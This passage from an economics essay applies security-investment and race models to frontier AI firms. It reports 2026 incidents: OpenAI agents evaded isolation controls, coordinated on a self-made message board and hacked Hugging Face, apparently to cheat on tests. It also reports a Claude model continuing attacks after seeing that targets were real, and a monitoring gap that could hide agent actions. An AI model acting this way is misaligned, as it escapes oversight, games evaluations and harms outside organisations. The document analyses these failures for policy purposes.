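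A public-benefit duty could raise the weight that directors give to other people's losses. Even a weight of 0.05 would raise spending from $161 million to $198 million and cut the risk to 1.4 percent. But the duty to balance interests does not specify a weight, and directors could comply with it while giving outsiders very little. Courts can also raise the weight by making firms pay for those losses. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to gauge how much external harm firms actually bear.

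The charitable pledges of Anthropic's founders might have a similar effect. A founder who keeps a fifth of their stake bears a fifth as much of the cost of security and of the firm's losses from a breach, so the balance between the two stays the same. But the founder still cares about strangers as much as before, so that concern counts five times as much relative to money, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.2. This works only if the founder cares less about the charity's money than about their own. A founder who wants to donate as much as possible has the same incentive as before the pledge.

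The argument about market share concerns damage to the AI industry as a whole. After a serious breach at one firm, customers might become wary of every firm's models, or a government might restrict them all. If each firm bore this damage in proportion to its revenue, a firm with 10 percent of the market would count only a tenth of it when deciding how much to spend on security, while a monopolist would count all of it. The average share counted, weighted by market share, equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates the index at 2,086, which would imply an average of about 21 percent. In the example, with $20 billion of industry-wide damage, a firm with a tenth of the market spends $195 million on security and one with half of it spends $271 million.

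Concentration can also weaken a firm's incentive to spend on security. Suppose that $3 billion of the firm's $5 billion loss would come from customers moving to a competitor. If no competitor is good enough, the firm loses only $2 billion, and it accepts a 5 percent risk. A larger market share also doesn't make the firm bear more of the harm outside the industry, such as a hospital's losses from an attack. Whether concentration improves security therefore depends on which losses are bigger, and nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

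Short horizons reduce L because owners discount losses that arrive later. At a yearly discount rate r, a delay of T years lowers the owner's best level of spending by k·r·T. With a rate of 15 percent and a delay of five years, the owner spends $75 million less and leaves a risk of 4.2 percent. Investors who expect to sell their shares before the damage appears would discount that damage even more. Founders who cannot be outvoted have more reason to consider the long run, but they may still rush to release the next model.

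A model's short commercial life makes the problem worse. Once the firm has released a better model, it has little to lose from the theft of the old one. A thief can still use the old model to find software flaws, so the harm to others may fall much more slowly than the owner's loss.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists who study security spending usually start from a more general model. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, concluded that a firm should spend only a small fraction of the loss it expects from a breach. In their model a firm has a set of information with vulnerability v, the probability of a breach under current conditions. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to get the largest net benefit:

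[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

For two broad families of the curve S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds v·L/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss.

The exponential curve in the invented example stays under the same ceiling. If y stands for p₀·L/k, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(y)/y, which peaks at 1/e when y = e. The owner who counts only private losses spends 32 percent of an expected loss of $500 million. The owner who counts all harm spends more than twice as much, but that is less than 8 percent of an expected loss of $5 billion. This share is therefore a poor measure of how careful a firm is.

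Mathematicians later extended the 37 percent result to many other curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model. But the result does not hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case in which a firm may need to spend up to 50 percent.

The models differ more on whether a more vulnerable firm should spend more. With the exponential curve, it always should. In the Gordon-Loeb model, it depends on how much the extra money reduces the risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an imaginary maker of household appliances that divides its data into sets and protects each one separately. For data worth $100 million, the company spends $4 million if the chance of a breach is 60 percent, but less if the chance is 80 percent. The guide assumes that the most exposed data have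 the easiest problems to fix, so the first few million dollars remove most of the risk.

A firm may also spend little on protecting a highly vulnerable system because it thinks the money would be wasted. For example, a developer that believes a leading foreign intelligence service will get in regardless might, to maximize profit, defend only against criminals and ordinary hackers. This could be the wrong choice for public security, since theft by a hostile state may matter most.

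Later work by Gordon, Loeb and others added external harm to the model. According to the guide, the total social cost is the firm's own loss plus losses to other organisations and individuals, the same split as in the invented example. The numbers are still hard to find. An appliance maker can at least look at breaches of customer data elsewhere, but a frontier firm has hardly any record of stolen frontier models from which to estimate p₀ or k. These economic models are therefore more useful for showing the direction of an incentive than for setting a budget.

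Both models also assume that a firm can buy security a little at a time. Stopping a capable state might instead require rebuilding the data centre and changing how every researcher works, with little benefit until all of it is finished. Small amounts of concern for outsiders then do much less to improve security. Suppose the owner in the example has reached a 2 percent risk and could cut it to 0.1 percent with a single $600 million programme. The programme is worth doing because it would reduce total expected harm by $950 million, but the owner would save only $95 million of that. An owner who gave outsiders' losses a weight of 0.2 would still refuse, and the weight would have to be about 0.6 before the programme looked worthwhile.

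### Competition among a developer's customers

Companies that use a frontier model in their own products also have reasons to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to two or more competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers.

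The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps.

Using the model lowers a firm's production costs but exposes it to accidents. With n for the provider's safety data and f for the firm's own, the firm's cost per unit is

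c = a + b/(f + n^ρ)^β

The term a is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, b is how much poor training costs the firm, and β is how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own data do. The second term has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach curves. Unlike the provider's training, which benefits every customer, a firm's own training benefits only that firm.

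Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the downstream firms, which are travel agencies in his example, aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer product lowers an agency's accident costs and lets it take business from the others, so they all invest to win the same customers. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, under his formulas each firm aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise joint profit.

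The provider may invest too little in safety. In the main version of the economic model, it pays nothing for accidents and benefits from safety only because customers will pay more for a safer AI system. Bargaining leaves part of that benefit with the customers. They would gain as a group by paying the provider to invest more, but each negotiates alone.

A provider invests more in safety when it has more customers, because a single round of training then helps more firms. The effect of tougher competition among a fixed number of customers depends on how they pay. If they pay by the amount of text they process, the provider invests less as the customers' products become more alike. If they pay by subscription, the provider can invest more, less or the same amount. Competition can also reduce the total safety investment by the provider and its customers, because it cuts the profits that fund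 this investment.

None of this shows that competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would make their AI systems safer. Tsoy's main model has only one developer, and the competing firms are travel agencies. An appendix informally discusses the case of several developers. There, a competing developer gives customers a better alternative, which lowers the fee but does not change the level of safety investment. However, that version assumes that developers gain nothing by releasing first and that safety work does not delay a release. Race models, which are used to study the pressure to release first, assume the opposite on both points.

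Tsoy also considers different harms, excluding catastrophic risks and concentrating on errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. More of this training would not stop someone from copying the weights. Security agencies also do not compete as travel agencies do. A police force that arrests the wrong person on a model's advice does not lose business to another police force, so it lacks the main reason that Tsoy's firms have for investing.

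In his model, if a government only moves existing liability from customers to the provider, the provider charges a higher fee and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents; otherwise it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall. Minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, although very strict ones could make firms stop using the AI model or drive the provider out of the market.

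### Evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear power offers a better test of whether a stronger profit motive weakens safety, because price-regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The buyers were independent power producers, which had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors.

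In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman reports that safety improved after the sales. Reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction. Workers also received less radiation. She adds that her estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the reactors also ran more after the sales, raising generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

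The improvement may be much smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect shrank and became less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same journal. Together, the two studies give little support to the fear that the sales made reactors less safe, but the evidence that the sales made them safer depends heavily on data from 2008 and 2009.

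Hausman's explanation for the improvement fits the investment model. An independent producer loses valuable sales whenever its reactor stops, so an unsafe event costs it far more than the repairs. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose. Selling a reactor to an independent producer therefore raised L, the owner's loss from an unsafe event.

An AI firm has good commercial reasons to prevent outages, but those reasons do not automatically extend to preventing theft of its models or misuse by paying customers. Theft does not reduce sales the way an outage does, because the firm still has its copy of the weights, its servers keep running, and customers may not notice anything.

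Hausman also warns that her data cannot measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe. She thinks limited liability gives operators too little reason to prevent one, and that her result depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs because there are few future profits to protect. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management for frontier AI was still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law.

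Other research on nuclear power suggests that ownership is only part of the explanation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links longer licensing reviews to fewer reportable safety events. Wolak and Taylor, comparing nuclear power with finance, attribute part of the nuclear industry's relative success to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-funded non-profit that monitors plants closely and gives their operators strong incentives to reduce risk. Wolak and Taylor also warn that restructuring electricity markets created new conflicts between safety and profit.

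Liability also seems to affect what operators do. The Price-Anderson Act required American nuclear plants to keep about $660 million of financial cover for accidents, partly through an industry self-insurance scheme. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) found that operators installed safety systems faster as the premiums under this scheme rose. The model predicts this response when the owner's share of the loss goes up, although the $660 million was small compared with the damage a major accident could cause.

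Studies of other power plants mostly measure reliability or cost, so they are weaker evidence about safety. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites research on Indian states that moved their coal-fired plants into separate companies. Forced outages fell by 25 percent and the plants were available 10 percent more often. The state still owned them, so better management evidently did not require a private owner. In Britain, restructuring and privatising the state electricity generator cut costs by an estimated 5 percent. Some of the saving came from switching fuels and building less expensive plants, which does not show that existing plants became safer.

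The American reactor sales also involved a narrower change than the ones at issue in AI. Existing reactors passed from owners with regulated prices to owners that sold at market prices, whereas frontier firms already sell at market prices and build new systems every few months. Hausman's comparison does not cover founder control, a trust that elects directors or a public-benefit duty. Most reactor malfunctions also do not involve an opponent who studies the defences to find a way around them, as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model would.

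## What the firms have done to secure their systems

If the investment model is right, a profit-seeking owner guards an AI model well against losses to the firm and less well against losses to outsiders. In 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Each firm then had to decide what to give up to prevent a repeat, and those decisions can be compared with the investment model's predictions.

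### What needs protecting

Besides its weights, a firm has to secure its training environments, the computers on which it trains and tests unfinished models. It also has to keep agents that can run programs or use the internet within their assigned tasks. Finally, it must control customer access, because a hostile group that can rent a model doesn't need to steal it.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus warns investors about theft by foreign states and by insiders, including people who get jobs at the company under a false identity. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that someone could bypass the safeguards against misuse or switch them off by mistake, and that checks on customers vary with how they buy access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude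 Code tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Better protection of the model weights would not have stopped the group, because it was using Anthropic's own service.

The techniques used to build a model are even harder to protect than its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a firm can keep the weights in one place, but the techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

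### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, says the team also identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

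| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |

Security levels 4 and 5 matter most for an army that plans operations with a commercial model, since its likely opponents are states. Level 5 is still mostly a goal. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn that goal into requirements for data centres, appeared only in May 2026.

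It is hard to find out which RAND security level any firm has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only her own estimate. Google's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but these recommendations do not show that Google has met them.

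Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not state programmes aimed at Anthropic, so they correspond at most to RAND's level 3. Two months earlier, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company confirmed that it had set up an in-house security team and an executive risk council. It had also promised to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, but outsiders can't work out a RAND level from such measures.

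A firm can also change its own commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped this promise before releasing Opus 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined which capabilities would require ASL-4. The new definition left out the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised.

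### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

RAND's levels measure how well a firm keeps attackers out. In the best-documented failure of 2026, the attack came from inside OpenAI and hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They shared what they found on a message board they had made, and in the days after 10 July they broke into Hugging Face.

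The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

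OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the gaps it knew about and let the tests resume. The managers in charge did not know about the message board. The agents were online again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

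Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the forbidden activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's reconstruction, says OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

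These events only partly fit the prediction that firms will invest too little in security. OpenAI resumed testing within days, as a firm worried about delay would. But agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so a profit-seeking owner had good reason to follow up the sighting in May. In the simple investment model, the owner knows the risks, but the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the tests did not have the information.

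OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July.

### One contractor behind four firms' incidents

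Irregular, the company that Lahav runs, builds simulated networks on which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. Some of these networks were connected to the real internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said they were offline. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the resulting break-ins to May, while Anadolu Agency reported that those involving Anthropic's models went back to April.

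After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, involving six runs and the production systems of three organisations. In one incident, malicious code from a Claude model ran on 15 real computers. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 systems after it failed to reach its intended target. Anthropic was the first to discover the incidents, and it told Irregular and went public on 30 July. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the victims had not noticed anything until then.

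The other firms acknowledged their incidents separately. OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's. Meta confirmed its incident the same week. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, Meta had heard about it from Irregular and promised to publish a full review. Google confirmed only on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

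Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. But on 7 August it would not tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular's account is right, Google already knew of the problem by then, but the public did not learn of it for another six weeks. Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August but did not give the total number of break-ins.

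Constantin treats this mainly as poor management of a supplier, because the models could get online without defeating any barrier. Some specialists quoted in StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* also consider the alarm exaggerated, since the models' task was to attack realistic targets. Their argument is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs that reached a real company with the same name as the fictional target, the model found evidence that the system was real but continued. A better-behaved model would have stopped there, even with the faulty setup.

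Irregular has about 35 employees, and few other organisations can do the same work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have different owners and competing models, yet one small contractor's mistake exposed all four. Corrigan's worry about a digital monoculture therefore applies to the firms' suppliers as well as to the firms. Measures of market concentration among developers do not cover this dependence on shared suppliers.

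The four firms also had little incentive to check Irregular's work, because a careful inspection by any one of them would have protected the others, so each could leave it to another firm. The check would probably have taken little effort. Lahav says in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) that the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular corrected this the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with the company.

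### What the firms gave up

OpenAI announced its first large sacrifice on 18 August. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. One reason was the attack on Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Another was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework.

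OpenAI said the new safeguards took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The second pause came a month later. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to separate incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

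During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents succeeded, and the company fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

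METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

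In late September Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may have cost more than either pause, since a firm can catch up on training but earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. The decision also made commercial sense, because customers would hesitate to give an agent access to their systems if it might exceed its permissions.

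Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It still released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as the firm speeding up. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google is not known to have paused anything in response to its incident.

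OpenAI and Anthropic made these sacrifices after incidents had become public, which could have led the owners to act even if they cared no more about outsiders than before. Publicity increases a firm's own expected loss because customers, courts and lawmakers are paying attention. The owner also learns from an incident that a breach is more likely than it had thought. In the earlier example, the owner counts only its own $5 billion loss. If it raises its estimate of the chance of a breach with no security spending from 10 to 20 percent, the best amount for it to spend rises from $161 million to $230 million.

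### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus must list risks to shareholders, so it gives some idea of which losses a firm expects to bear itself. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by four of its models and warned that such incidents could damage its reputation and finances. In one case, the model changed system settings and read a person's private information.

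Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with any firm's frontier model could bring public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry. The investment model includes this kind of industry-wide damage. The warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not how much the company spends because of it.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing and 38 in SpaceX's, which runs to more than 250 pages. The difference is weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful, because listing a risk takes little effort and helps protect a company if investors later sue.

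Spending on security would be a better measure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) cites the prospectus for Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and its agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, but reports no comparable figure for security. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, which would not be surprising in a document meant to sell shares.

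### Comparing the firms by ownership

| Firm | Control in mid-2026 | Published commitment | Disclosed incidents | Costly response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors | Responsible Scaling Policy | Three organisations through Irregular's tests; a fourth incident disclosed in September | Halted outside hacking tests; paused riskier training for several weeks |
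| OpenAI | Private benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Preparedness Framework | Hugging Face; a website through Irregular's tests; limited internet access in September | Pauses of two weeks and 11 days; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Google | Listed parent company; two founders hold most votes | Frontier Safety Framework | Three companies through Irregular's tests | None known |
| Meta | Listed company; Zuckerberg holds most votes | Frontier AI Framework | One outside service through Irregular's tests | A Muse model delayed |
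| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk holds most votes | Risk Management Framework | None known | None known |

The two public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic, appear to have given up the most, but five firms are too few to show that their legal form is the reason. If legal form had no effect, these two would still be the top two by chance one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two firms out of five.

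OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the others in more than their legal form. They depend on AI for nearly all of their revenue, while Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so a loss of trust in their models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic a larger part of their business. OpenAI also had the largest known incident, and its larger response may reflect the greater damage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public stockholders at the time, so these events are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave now that it is listed.

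The Irregular incidents allow a closer comparison, because the same fault affected four firms at about the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed the incidents within about a week of each other, and Google took seven weeks longer. Meta and Google are both listed companies under founder control, so ownership does not explain the difference between them. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic found the problem itself, while newspaper reports helped bring the incidents at Meta and Google to light.

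The number of incidents that a firm discloses is also a poor measure of its security. It depends on three things:

D = N × q × r

Here D is the number of incidents disclosed, N is the number that happened, q is the share the firm finds, and r is the share of found incidents it makes public. A firm that has 10 incidents, finds 8 and publishes all 8 will look worse than a firm that has 40, finds 10 and publishes 5.

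Both q and r probably vary widely between firms. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, whereas Meta learned of its incident from a contractor. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number may mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than other firms' agents, or that OpenAI has looked harder. Victims can't report every incident that the firms miss, because some victims never notice.

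Outside evaluators could make the figures more comparable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with them, but also describes doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are. An evaluator that can study only a week chosen by the firm, as METR and Redwood did in July, cannot estimate how many incidents the firm has missed.

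To estimate the effect of ownership, researchers would need every firm to report incidents, including near misses, under the same definition and deadline. They would also need to know how many tests each firm ran, how many of those could reach the internet, and how thoroughly someone had searched the logs. An outside team could estimate q by searching a random sample of logs at each firm with the same method. Contractors would have to keep records too. SC Media proposes that evaluators record the configuration of every test, so they can trace the affected runs if they find a fault months later.

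Researchers would also need figures for security staff, spending and delays, along with independent assessments against RAND's levels. With several years of such records, they could apply Hausman's before-and-after comparison to AI firms whose ownership changes. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is one such change, and a listing by OpenAI would be another. The comparison works only if the records begin before the change, and the public record on Anthropic before its listing is mostly what the company chose to disclose.

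## Pressure from rivals

A frontier firm that forbids a use of its model, or delays a release to secure it, has to consider what its competitors will do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security agency offers a contract worth 200, which either of two firms could do, and wants the supplier to drop a usage restriction. Dropping it costs a firm 60, because some staff leave, other customers object, and the owner cares somewhat about the harm. If both firms keep the restriction, the agency has to accept it, and they share the contract. If only one drops it, that firm gets the whole contract.

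| What the firm earns | Rival keeps the restriction | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the restriction | 100 | 0 |
| Firm drops it | 140 | 40 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 40 more by dropping the restriction. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 40 each, although each would earn 100 if both kept it. A sole supplier would keep the restriction, because it would earn 200 with it and only 140 without it. This assumes that the agency has to buy. If the agency might do without the model, a sole supplier keeps the restriction only if it thinks the agency is at least 70 percent likely to accept it.

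Some firms would lose more than others by giving in. In the two-firm game, a firm that would lose more than 100 refuses whatever its rival does, but the use still goes ahead because the rival takes the contract. A firm may also refuse for purely commercial reasons rather than on principle. With four firms at the original cost of 60, the last one to give in would lose 60 to gain a quarter share worth 50, so one of the four would stay out.

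Firms that expect to bid against each other again have more reason to hold back. Suppose each keeps the restriction as long as all the others do, and drops it permanently once anyone else has. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payment in the next round is worth today as a fraction of the same payment now. Keeping the restriction pays if

100/(1 − δ) ≥ 140 + 40δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.4

With three firms, each earns about 67 a round if all keep the restriction and about 7 if none does, and δ must be at least 0.55 for the restriction to hold. A firm with yearly contracts and a 15 percent discount rate has a δ of 0.87, so discounting alone would not make it drop the restriction. But it must also expect another round. At that discount rate, the chance of another round must be at least 46 percent with two firms and 63 percent with three. A firm that thinks the next contract will settle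 who supplies the army for a decade may drop the restriction immediately.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If rivals take two rounds to detect that a firm has dropped the restriction, the required discount factors rise to 0.63 and 0.74. The terms of classified contracts are hard to see from outside, and a firm that loses a bid may blame its own price or model rather than suspect that a rival dropped the restriction. Even patient, well-informed firms could all drop it from the start, since no firm gains by being the only one to keep it.

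### Models of a race to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

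A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s·e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, the gain equals the cost:

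s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, each additional team and each increase in hostility makes them less careful.

If every team knows all teams' capabilities, safety depends on Δ, the leader's capability margin over the second team. The leader can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. Two evenly matched teams therefore take almost no precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

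| Teams | Hostility (e) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

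The teams also lose by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) derives each team's expected payoff from the same model. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability, with μ = 2, the payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

Information about rivals has opposite effects in the two games. In the contract game, firms need it to notice that another firm has given in. In the race, a team that learns how close its rival is may be tempted to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, warns that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the dangers.

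The model has only one race and one winner, whereas real firms sell side by side and release new AI models every few months. It also treats safety purely as a handicap, but Tsoy's travel agencies pay for a safer AI model because it helps them win customers. Finally, it assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race over many rounds, and those who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk alone. This difference matters because a firm has more reason to be careful if it bears the loss itself. When criminals use a leaked AI model against hospitals, the harm is closer to the shared kind.

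*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. Participants' choices depended on how their opponent behaved, who was ahead, and how the first round went. The evidence is tentative at best because the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, the race was short, and participants risked only their own payoffs.

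Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a more recent model to separate two reasons for racing. A firm that arrives first is more likely to win the commercial prize, and each firm bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard, a measure of accumulated catastrophe risk, before a firm will accept the delay. Under a rule that binds all N firms, the answer is the monthly discount rate, r. For a firm in a race it is

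N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

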